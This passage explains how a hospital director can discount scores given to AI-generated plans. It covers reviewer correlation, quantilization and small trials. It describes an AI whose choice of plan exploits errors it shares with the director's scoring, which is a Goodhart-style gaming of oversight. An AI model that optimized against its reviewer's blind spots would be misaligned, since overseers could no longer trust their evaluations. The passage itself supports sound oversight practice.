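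The director can measure how reliable scores are, and so how much to discount them, by having two reviewers independently score the same random sample of AI plans. If their scores have a correlation of 0.6 and the average plan is worth 10 minutes, a plan that the director puts at 18 minutes should be budgeted at no more than 14.8. The sample should come from several batches, because Shah and Li warn that repeated scores and rival candidates from one pool are not independent evidence of how the whole procedure performs. It should consist of AI plans because experts' sound judgment of human ideas did not carry over to AI ideas.

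This discount corrects for the reviewers' noise but not for the shared error. In the worked example, multiplying by the correlation of 0.83 lowers the winner's average review score from 2.56 to 2.13, close to the true 2.05. If the AI predicts the director's score perfectly, the same discount gives 2.56, which is 0.51 too high.

Demski points to quantilization, choosing at random from a top fraction of the options, as a possibly safer alternative to taking the top plan. If the system in the worked example picked at random from its ten best plans out of 100, the director's overstatement would fall from 0.51 to 0.35, but the true gain would also fall, from 2.05 to 1.41. With normally distributed errors, a simple discount is better because it corrects the forecast without giving up a better plan. Quantilization makes sense only if extreme errors are concentrated at the very top of the ranking.

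A small trial gives the best evidence about an error that the AI and the director share. The hospital could put a doctor at the front desk for two weeks and measure how long patients wait, which doesn't depend on the AI's opinion or the director's. Further reading of the plan can't provide that evidence. The results of such a short trial are noisy, and some plans are too large or too dangerous to try in part. Where a trial is possible, the director can approve it based on the review and wait for the results before deciding on the full plan.
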